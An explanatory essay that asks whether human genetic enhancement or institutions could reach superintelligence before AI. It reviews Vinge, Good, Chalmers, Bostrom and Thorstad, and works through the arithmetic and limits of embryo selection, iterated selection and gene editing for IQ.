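# Could enhanced humans or institutions reach superintelligence before machines, and would people refuse to build the machines?

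## What is claimed, and how a route to superintelligence can be measured

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in nearly those words in a 2014 book, according to a reader's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020). A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it beats people at only one thing. Most people who expect a superintelligence expect it to be a machine. They expect a company or government to build and train AI systems until one reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it matches people across the full range of intellectual work, and then to continue development from there.

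Two objections to that expectation are common. One is that enhancing people, or organising and equipping them better, is an easier way to reach superintelligence. The other is that people would be too reluctant to build a superintelligent machine. The *machine route* to superintelligence is deliberately building and training AI systems. The *human route* is changing people themselves, through their genes, implants, or whole brain emulation, which copies a brain into software that behaves as the brain does. The *institutional route* works through firms, states or networks of many people.

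Bostrom's definition leaves open what the intellect consists of. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, describes the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster than they are. Different routes can lead to different forms. A firm can only be the collective kind, a person with altered genes would presumably be the quality kind, and a copied brain on fast hardware would start out as the speed kind.

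The familiar scale for people is IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, and on the bell curve that the scale assumes, roughly one in a billion would score above 190. IQ ranks people against each other, so it is useful for comparing methods of enhancement, but it stops being useful somewhere near the top of the human range, and nobody knows what an IQ of 300 would mean.

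The statistician I. J. Good explained why the step beyond human level might be quick. In a 1965 passage that *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), takes as its starting point, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation stops before that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

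### Vinge's essay of 1993

Both claims have roots in one short essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, presented it at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. His "singularity" is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and the old models of human affairs stop working. He listed four ways in which it might come:

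- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect

All the ways except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware up to then. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

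He then argued that people were overlooking work on networks and interfaces, which seemed mundane beside AI but could also lead to superhuman intelligence. He called this approach intelligence amplification, which means using tools, interfaces and networks to raise what people can do while they remain in charge of the thinking. He thought it was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human case. Adding to a mind that works ought to be easier than first working out what people really are and then building a machine that is all of that. He pointed out that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He also proposed intelligence amplification projects, including chess tournaments for human-computer teams and software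 to make a working group more effective than its members.

People who cite this passage to support genetic enhancement take it further than Vinge did. The easier road he described relied mainly on networks and interfaces. He gave biology only one line in his list and, later, some speculation about connecting animal embryos to simulated neural structures.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds a thinking machine must first work out how human thinking works. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to a symposium of 26 articles on his paper, Chalmers rejected that assumption, which another critic had relied on. He wrote that artificial evolution and machine learning might take a course quite different from that of human intelligence, so complete self-knowledge is not required. The AI systems of the 2020s did come from learning algorithms, without anyone first having a complete theory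 of the mind.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He expected progress to continue because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and because a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument is about incentives, and the essay does not cover the historical question of whether people have given up profitable technologies out of fear.

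### First, easiest, best

Calling human enhancement the "more likely route" to superintelligence can mean that it will arrive first, that it is the easiest to achieve, or that it is the best to aim for. The easiest route may not be the first to arrive, and the best one to aim for may be neither. For example, having a child requires no invention, but it takes at least about two decades for a newborn to become a working scientist. A hard project with a lot of funding may finish before an easy one with none.

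Vinge was judging which route is easier when he wrote of an "easier road". Bostrom was discussing which route to aim for in a 2014 article for The Conversation, where he called enhancing humanity's own biological cognition first "perhaps the most attractive path". He said this would not let people keep up with the machines, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so bring forward the day when machines overtake them. He favoured it anyway because he wanted more competent people to be in charge of the transition.

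Chalmers holds a similar pair of views. His first maxim for reaching a good outcome is "Human-based AI first (if possible)", meaning enhanced or emulated people, whose basic values would be familiar. But he thinks it entirely possible that other research programmes will get there sooner, and unrealistic to try to deter them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent machines would be a catastrophe, also support augmenting human intelligence. But they answer "No" to the question in the title of their web page, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also starts from the danger of AGI, and appeals for money and talent to improve human brains. A commenter on *We have to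 Upgrade* expects enhancement to keep people level with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, and sees its value in helping people make better early decisions about how to build AGI.

So a person who says "enhancement is the better route" and a person who says "AI will get there first" may not disagree. People do disagree about which route to aim for, though, and Vinge doubts that enhancement is the better one. He had hoped to show that amplifying people was clearly safer, but could not. He argues that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and that people's evolutionary inheritance makes them treat competition as deadly. He suggests that a creature made from scratch might be more benign.

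### Five yardsticks

How soon a route could reach superintelligence and how easy it would be are questions of fact, or at least of forecast. Comparing a gene-edited child with a data centre on either question requires measures that apply to both, and five are enough.

The first thing to measure is the level of intelligence a route can reach, since many methods raise intelligence but few seem likely to raise it very far. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Chalmers that human intelligence is already growing, through culture and through the Flynn effect, the rise of about three IQ points a decade that researchers have found in test scores. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points, or six SDs, in 300 years. The average person of the 2300s would then be as intelligent as the top one in a billion today, but still well short of superintelligence by Chalmers's standard. The trend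 may also be ending, according to *SRG 4*, another instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book. One of the group's commenters pointed out that somebody three SDs above the mathematician John von Neumann would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field, and the definition of superintelligence requires expertise in virtually all of them.

A route can also be measured by the length of its improvement cycle, the time from one improved generation to the next. This includes making and testing the new generation and, for people, waiting for them to grow up.

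It also matters whether each gain helps to produce the next. Iodine in a child's diet raises intelligence once, whereas better chips can help to design the chips that follow. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, reports the technologist Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its next chips on computers made possible by its existing ones. Decades of this feedback loop have produced steady growth and no explosion. The comparison therefore has to include the size of each return as well as whether a loop exists.

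When people compare routes to superintelligence, they most often forget to ask whether the result can be copied. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, observed that a new copy of an artificial intellect can start with everything its predecessors knew. Human beings start as infants, so a laboratory that spends a fortune on producing one human genius can't then copy that person.

The last measure is what must still be invented, and the human route has traditionally done well on it. In 2009, Bostrom thought that approaches modelled on the brain were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart a system they know is intelligent. But he allowed that some unnatural or hybrid approach might well get there sooner.

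### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Good's reasoning takes up a few lines. Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is a steeper requirement than Bostrom's. The argument then runs:

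1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a lack of will, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers considered lack of will the most likely defeater.

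He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that its users can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution all look extendible. Biological reproduction, the standard method at present, is not, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children, though he allows that genetic engineering might change that. Emulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Its makers could run it faster, run many copies together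 or alter it, but those would be further methods.

Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers start at level *G* and the first AI+ exceeds them by a factor δ > 1. If the thesis holds, each generation can multiply the level by at least δ, so the *n*th generation reaches at least δⁿ × *G*. A hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up, which is 49 if each generation improves by a tenth (δ = 1.1).

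Here the measures start to distinguish the routes. With the same gain per step and the same feedback, 49 generations take about half a century if each lasts one year, but about 1,200 years if each lasts 25.

Chalmers's argument does not require a single thing called "intelligence", which many psychologists and philosophers doubt exists. *G* can be any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, as long as the abilities people care about rise with it. But the argument does require that gains not shrink too quickly from one step to the next. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to a 2.5% gain, and so on by halves, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion.

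In Chalmers's scheme, an intelligence explosion could begin with enhanced brains, because a person with better cognition might find methods of enhancement that nobody has now. He expects this to be "at best a first stage" as long as the system keeps a biological core, since biological processing is likely to have a top speed and the brain's architecture may well set limits of its own. At some point either the enhancers dispense with the biological core or somebody designs a wholly new system, and in both cases something other than a brain continues the explosion. He also counts people with implants as artificial, and hence as possible AI+. This matters when comparing forecasts, because a cyborg that reached superintelligence first would count as a machine under his definitions but as an enhanced human under the ones used here.

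### Good's argument with a person in it

If Good's reasoning is sound for machines, it might be just as sound for people. One participant in the discussion under *SRG 4* rewrote the passage with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person far surpasses everyone else in all intellectual activities. Improving people is one of those activities, so this person could produce still better people, and there would be an intelligence explosion. Another participant replied that the argument looked fine, with the same caveats as the original. The philosopher David Pearce has seriously defended a version of it. He argues that people will edit their own genes, with narrow AI helping them find the errors, in a loop of mutual enhancement that ends in superintelligence.

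The same logic applies when people are substituted for machines, but less of the work is intellectual. Designing a better person may well be a purely intellectual problem, but producing one takes a pregnancy and an upbringing, and even an ultraintelligent geneticist cannot avoid either by thinking harder. She also has to wait to find out whether the design was any good. A machine's designer has to wait too, since chip factories take years to build, but many software improvements need no new factory.

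Chalmers discusses a similar substitution, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so superteachers would train better superteachers, and there would be a teaching explosion, but nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that no simple extension of ordinary training produces a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. At higher levels of skill, the capacity of the pupil's brain may set a limit. He concedes that AI design raises the same questions, although a defender of Good can say that it differs from teaching on each point. Pearce's version is stronger than the superteacher argument because genetic change alters the brain that imposes the limit, though genetic change is still slow.

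The rewritten argument has another weakness. By Good's own premise, an ultraintelligent person would also excel at designing machines. Some such people would choose to work on software, which they could test the same day, rather than on enhancing people, who would take 25 years to be ready. This is Bostrom's point about enhancement hastening the machines. An intelligence explosion that began among people would therefore tend to move to software, where progress is faster.

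### Bostrom's ranking of the routes

Bostrom's 2014 book compares five routes. The summary in *SRG 4*, with the placing of AI from the 2020 chapter summary, gives these judgements:

| Route | Bostrom's judgement in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The most likely to reach superintelligence, though the path is less clear than the others and may contain sudden jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | Likely to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies |
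| Biological enhancement | Also likely to succeed by increments; genetics might yield a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived |
| Networks and organisations | Already improving gradually; a large connected system might become superintelligent, and the internet is a candidate |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to produce superintelligence, given the health risks, how well the senses already work, and other bottlenecks in the brain |

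The ranking mixes two scales, likelihood and clarity of path. AI ranks highest on the first and lowest on the second, while emulation and biology have paths that are easy to describe. Someone could therefore accept the whole table and still agree with Vinge that the human route is "easier". Bostrom thought that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. *Superintelligence 27*, from later in the same reading group, discusses the possibility that brain emulations arrive before AI, and that a second transition, to AI, might follow. Superintelligence is also more likely to arrive if there are several paths to it than if there is only one, although, as a commenter in the group objected, this inference is weaker if the paths depend on one another.

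### Whether any route explodes

All of this assumes that something will multiply, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) disputes. The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to reject the growth that is supposed to follow.

Sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders carry a heavy burden of proof. Good ideas get harder to find. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process goes at most ten times faster. Energy and capital run out, and the laws of physics set limits.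 Intelligence also seems to grow far more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also thinks the positive case is thin. Chalmers offers little support for the proportionality thesis beyond comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs no such thing. This is a single observation from the very beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes that resistance falls as intelligence rises, which makes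 growth faster still, approaching infinity within 18 months. He supports this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capability. Thorstad answers that the doublings took more and more research. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen.

These are good objections to a curve that goes to infinity, but they are weaker against superintelligence as such. Bostrom's definition sets a level without specifying how quickly a system must reach it, so a system could get there gradually. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Chalmers has the best reply, and it does not depend on proportionality. Even if intelligence levels off a little above the best human, a system at that level could still run faster, and its owners could run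 many copies of it. He imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years, and says the gap between that being and us is at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse.

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach a single human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life. His example suggests that speed alone is not enough. But Chalmers's fast workers start out above the best human, so the question for them is how much more they would achieve by doing vastly more work of that quality.

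His reply is available only to routes that can easily add speed and copies, as software can. Adding copies of enhanced people means more births, and Thorstad's bottleneck applies fully to them. If growing up takes 20 years of a 25-year cycle, eliminating the other five years would shorten the cycle by only a fifth. Institutions can add members, but each member still thinks at the usual pace. If Thorstad is right, forecasts for machines should come down a long way, but that is no reason to raise forecasts for the other routes.

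## Choosing and editing embryos for intelligence

Genetic enhancement is the best-known way humans might reach superintelligence, and parents can already buy a weak version of it. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor collects a woman's eggs, a laboratory fertilises them, and the clinic transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene disorders and for extra or missing chromosomes. Intelligence is harder to test for because thousands of genetic variants affect it, nearly all of them only slightly.

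A polygenic score adds up those effects. Researchers first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a higher result. To score a new genome, they multiply the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and add the results. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of the variance in IQ that it predicts (variance is the SD squared). According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, published scores for IQ already exceed an R² of 0.12. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between score and IQ, which is useful for comparing large groups but imprecise for judging one person.

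Siblings get different scores because each parent has two versions of every chromosome and passes on a random mixture of them. In the standard model, half of the score's variance in the population is among children of the same couple. The other half is between families, so a couple choosing among their own embryos cannot use it.

### One round of choosing

The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with taking one at random, is:

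gain = E[max of *n*] × 15 × √(R²/2)

Suppose R² is 0.12 and a couple has ten embryos. Predicted IQs across the population have an SD of 15 × √0.12, or 5.2 points. One couple's embryos have only half that variance, so their SD is 15 × √0.06, or 3.7 points. E[max of *n*] is how many SDs the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve is above the mean, on average. For ten draws it is 1.54, so choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 3.7, or about 5.7 IQ points, over choosing one at random.

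The same formula gives these gains, in IQ points, for other batches and other scores:

| Embryos | R² = 0.043 | R² = 0.12 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. With an R² of 0.12, a couple would need roughly 25,000 embryos to gain one SD. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts the number at tens of thousands and calls it infeasible. Enthusiasts also accept that the returns diminish. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for stronger methods, gives a gain of 10.5 points for 100 embryos and only 11.5 for 200.

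The right-hand column shows the case that Shulman and Bostrom considered in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table, they simulated ten million couples and assumed that siblings' IQs have an SD of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos then gains 11.5 points. In the formula, an SD of 7.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.5, so they in effect assumed a score that captures half the variance in IQ. That is reasonable for a perfect score, but it is about four times the R² of the scores Benson-Tilsen cites, which doubles the gain.

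The blog post calls an SD of 7.5 IQ points conservative because the usual range is 7 to 11. But the higher values suit siblings' measured IQs, which also differ because of illness, schooling and luck, and no embryo test can detect those. *My sister is smarter than me* (2016) reports, from the same paper, an average gap of 8.4 points between two siblings. This gap restates the assumption rather than independently confirming it, since two random draws from a bell curve with an SD of 7.5 differ by about 8.5 points on average. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

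*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated the gain from selection using simulated embryos, because nobody can compare real embryos with the adults they would all have become. The team randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests into 500 virtual couples, then generated children by the ordinary rules of inheritance. The existing score they used predicted 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, with a range across couples of about 1 to 7. With five embryos, the usual yield of an IVF cycle, the average gain was about 2.5 points.

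They also tested the method on 28 large families with almost ten adult children each, treating the siblings as embryos from one batch. The trait was height, for which their score predicted about a quarter of the variance, far more than for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 was shorter than the siblings' average. An average gain is therefore a poor guide to what one couple will get. For IQ, the team considered a favourable case with ten embryos, average parents, and a score that predicts 15% of the variance. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but with a 95% range of about 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average.

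### Why parents get less than the formula gives

Genetic scores predict test results less well within families than between them. Parents who carry variants associated with high test results also tend to provide a home that raises their children's results, so part of a score's accuracy in the general population comes from the home. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part doesn't help in choosing between them. The scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies.

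Usable embryos are scarce as well. Karavani and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of embryos had the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman was 35, and 60% when she was 40. Even a healthy embryo with the top score may fail to implant, and the parents then try the second best. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from an ideal batch of ten embryos with the best polygenic score of 2016 would have gained about 3 IQ points, but the estimated realistic gain was 0.4 points for one group and 0.7 for the other.

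Parents also care about traits other than IQ. If they give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits, so selecting for intelligence and three other traits halves the gain in intelligence.

Larger genetic studies will improve the scores. The share of variance in years of education that scores could predict rose from 3.2% to 11% when the sample grew from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million. But analysts have calculated low ceilings for the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Branwen's is 9 IQ points, for a score that uses all the common variants. Karavani and colleagues expected about 7 with a score based on a study of ten million people. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical recalculation, calculates 6 points while deliberately assuming a better score than researchers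 had published.

Companies that sell embryo screening do not claim much more than this. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* presents results from one of them, Herasight, whose score had an effect of about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them. Using 0.36 in place of √R² in the formula gives 5.9 points for the best of ten embryos and 4.4 for the best of five. A reader commented on Aporia that the company's online calculator showed about 7 points for the best of ten, assuming the chosen embryo implants. The firm and its critics therefore differ by only about a point on the size of the gain.

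They disagree much more about whether anyone has shown that it happens. Herasight's model is proprietary, the figures are its own, and Aporia is sympathetic to genetic enhancement, so none of this is independent validation. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, found that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it is not ready. Nobody can yet measure the effect on adult intelligence, because the first child from a screened embryo was born in mid-2020.

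A gain of six IQ points would matter to some parents, and it would matter more to a country if millions of parents selected embryos. But it is negligible as a step toward superintelligence, and more accurate genetic scores will not change that. Getting further by genetic means would require a stronger method than embryo selection.

### Repeating the choice in the laboratory

Shulman first described iterated embryo selection in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gets many generations of breeding into the time that people normally need for a fraction of one:

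1. Test a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and grow the cells into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains have built up, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Shulman and Bostrom calculated a gain of 11.5 points per round for a perfect score, which adds up to about 58 points after five rounds and 115 after ten. With an R² of 0.12, ten rounds would give 57. These sums are too high because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Once every embryo in the batch carries the better variant at a spot in the genome, there is nothing left to choose there. Breeding from close relatives also brings harmful recessive variants together, so the laboratory must start with many donors or use some of its selection to remove those variants. Either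 way, the final child is less closely related to the people who raise it, which some parents would not want.

Step 2 does not work in humans. Branwen described steady progress in turning ordinary cells into eggs, mostly in rodents, and guessed that the whole process was more than ten years away, perhaps decades. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues wrote that the technology was not close to use in human reproduction. Benson-Tilsen's longer review, *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (about 2025), favours the research but still lists growing eggs and sperm in the laboratory among the methods that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

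A possible shortcut is to select cells without making embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, halves the number of chromosomes and reshuffles the parental variants. In *Meiosis is all you need*, the blogger metacelsus proposed repeating meiosis in cultured cells and selecting the best cells after each round. Benson-Tilsen estimates in his overview that the procedure would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, once somebody has learned to induce meiosis in human cells that go on growing. This is the same missing step as above, and it is hard to tell when a laboratory has achieved it, because dying cells can contain about half the usual amount of DNA and so look as if they have been through meiosis.

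A cell needs more than the right genome to develop into a baby. Eggs, sperm and early embryos carry chemical marks on their DNA, collectively called the epigenome, that control which genes are active. A cell grown in a dish may have the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen regards correcting the epigenome as the main bottleneck, ahead of better scores and assembling the genome. Biologists do not fully understand which epigenetic state leads to healthy development or how to put a cell into it.

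### Choosing chromosomes

The second method selects individual chromosomes before an embryo is formed. Some of an embryo's 46 chromosomes have high scores and others have low ones, so they largely cancel each other out. If a laboratory could pick the better of the two versions of each of the 23 chromosomes in each parent, it would make 46 small selections instead of one large selection among whole embryos.

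Suppose, for simplicity, that all 46 chromosomes contribute equally to the score and parents pass them on whole. Each chromosome then has an SD of 1/√46 of the population's SD, and the better of two beats the average by 0.56 of that SD. Over 46 chromosomes, the gain is 0.56 × √46, or about 3.8 SD on the score. With an R² of 0.12, this comes to about 20 IQ points, compared with 5.7 from choosing the best of ten embryos. Branwen's estimate, which assumes a more predictive score, is about 2 SD of the trait, or 30 points.

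Nobody has a way to pick out identified human chromosomes and transfer them intact for this purpose. Benson-Tilsen, who says he is not a biologist, uses this method to illustrate what he calls "layman's optimism", because moving a few chromosomes sounds simpler than it is. They are too small for the usual tools, sorting machines would probably break the DNA, and DNA in sperm is packed so tightly that it is very hard to access. He still thinks the method deserves work, because chromosomes taken from natural eggs or sperm might already carry the right epigenetic marks. His earlier post *Chromosome selection* (2022) describes a version that seems feasible already, but it can only produce cells with two full sets of chromosomes. An egg or a sperm has one set, so such a cell would still have to become a healthy embryo in some other way.

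### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only combine variants that the donors have. Editing changes the DNA, usually with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts or alters a chosen spot. In principle, editing could give a single embryo the better version of every relevant variant, without any breeding.

Visscher and colleagues modelled how editing embryos might affect disease. They simulated changing up to ten of the variants most strongly associated with an illness, assuming that these variants cause it. In their model, the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes fell from 10% to 0.2%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Editing only five sites would lower LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations. They guessed that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

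The cholesterol result does not apply to intelligence. It is so large because it comes from a few strongly protective variants that almost nobody has. The variants behind traits like IQ typically shift the trait by less than 1% of an SD per copy, or less than 0.15 IQ points. A gain of 7 SD, or 105 points, would therefore take at least 700 correct changes. Visscher and colleagues report that laboratories have engineered editing tools that can make dozens of separate edits, but that making hundreds at once is not currently possible.

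Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, and this is mostly unknown. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect on IQ can still predict it because it sits next to one that has an effect. Choosing an embryo with the predictive variant usually selects the causal one too, whereas editing the predictive variant alone does not change IQ. A score that is good enough for selection may therefore be useless for editing. If a tenth of the edited variants are the wrong ones and the effects are equal, a tenth of the predicted gain disappears. Each wrong edit may also do harm, as may cuts in unintended places.

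*Nature* published a reply alongside the paper, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025). It accepts that the modelling shows a theoretical reduction in disease risk, but objects that the technique involves considerable danger for uncertain benefits. The New World, a British publication, sided with the critics. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Visscher and colleagues list many of the same obstacles and call their proposal speculative. Both were discussing edits to prevent disease. The case for taking the same risks to raise a healthy child's IQ is weaker, because there is no illness to avoid.

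Biopolitical Times' *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, a critical 2026 piece, discusses the technology billionaires already investing in embryo editing and a new company in the field started by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie. Biopolitical Times opposes heritable editing, so its alarm is not evidence that the companies are close to success. Investment may speed up progress on safe and accurate editing, but a company that learned to correct one disease gene reliably would still be a long way from changing 700 variants for intelligence.

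### Editing adults

Adult gene editing would introduce the useful variants into an adult's brain cells. Its advantages are that the person can consent and does not have to grow up first. But an adult is past the childhood periods when the brain learns most readily, many of the genes that built the brain are no longer active, and some cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

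Gene editing in adults fails at delivery. The editing molecules have to reach a large share of the brain's cells and make many changes in each without damaging the DNA. The causal variants are as uncertain as they are for embryos, and some may act only before birth, in which case editing them in an adult would achieve nothing.

### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen aims much higher. He wants to create many people who are 7 SD above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205 if the scale went that far. On a bell curve, about one person in 800 billion would be that far above the mean, and 800 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. He chose 7 because he thinks managing the arrival of AGI requires solving philosophical problems that are too hard for anybody now alive.

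He converts selection to IQ using the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. With an R² just above one ninth, that correlation is about a third, so each SD on the score adds a third of an SD in IQ on average. If a laboratory made a genome 10 SD above average on the score, the average gain would be 3.3 SD in IQ, or about 50 points.

The arithmetic is right, but the result falls short of his goal. Fifty points would take an average child to 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches naturally. Getting from average to 7 SD above it with the same score would take 21 SD of selection, or 17.5 SD with the correlation of 0.4 that he uses in his longer review. He adds there that if only part of the correlation is causal, all his estimates for IQ must come down in proportion. Starting with donors well above average or using better scores would reduce the selection needed, so the target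 is not impossible in theory.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the effects keep adding up. Among eight billion people, the highest score would be a little over 6 SD above the mean. A genome at 10 SD is outside the range researchers have measured, and one at 17 or 21 SD is far outside it.

One participant in the reading group behind *SRG 4* objected that adding up the separate effects of genes is a mistake, because each gene's effect depends on which other genes a person has. Others replied that methods which assume the effects add up work well in practice and account for most of the heritability. The evidence supports them, but it comes from people in the ordinary range. A relationship that looks straight from −3 to +3 SD may bend well before +10, as almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall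 basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than 4 SD above average. That is encouraging, but he is only one man, and the researchers studied him because he was tall.

Breeders have used the same arithmetic to change traits in farm animals a great deal, which is better evidence that gains can accumulate. But selection for growth and production has also led to serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens. One reason is pleiotropy, in which a single variant affects several traits. In people, the variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. A side effect too small to notice in a child who gained 3 points could matter a good deal in one who gained 50. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

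Benson-Tilsen answers that strong methods leave room to select for health as well. This is plausible for known disorders for which researchers have good scores, but selecting for health would not protect against effects that appear only in combinations of variants that no living person has.

### Algernon's law

There is a general reason, known as Algernon's law, to suspect that large gains in intelligence have hidden disadvantages. The name comes from the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose enhanced intelligence does not last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, if evolution could have made some change to the human brain and did not, the change would not increase the number of descendants a person leaves. So if intelligence helps people reproduce, any change that increases it must either have other disadvantages or be one that evolution could not have made.

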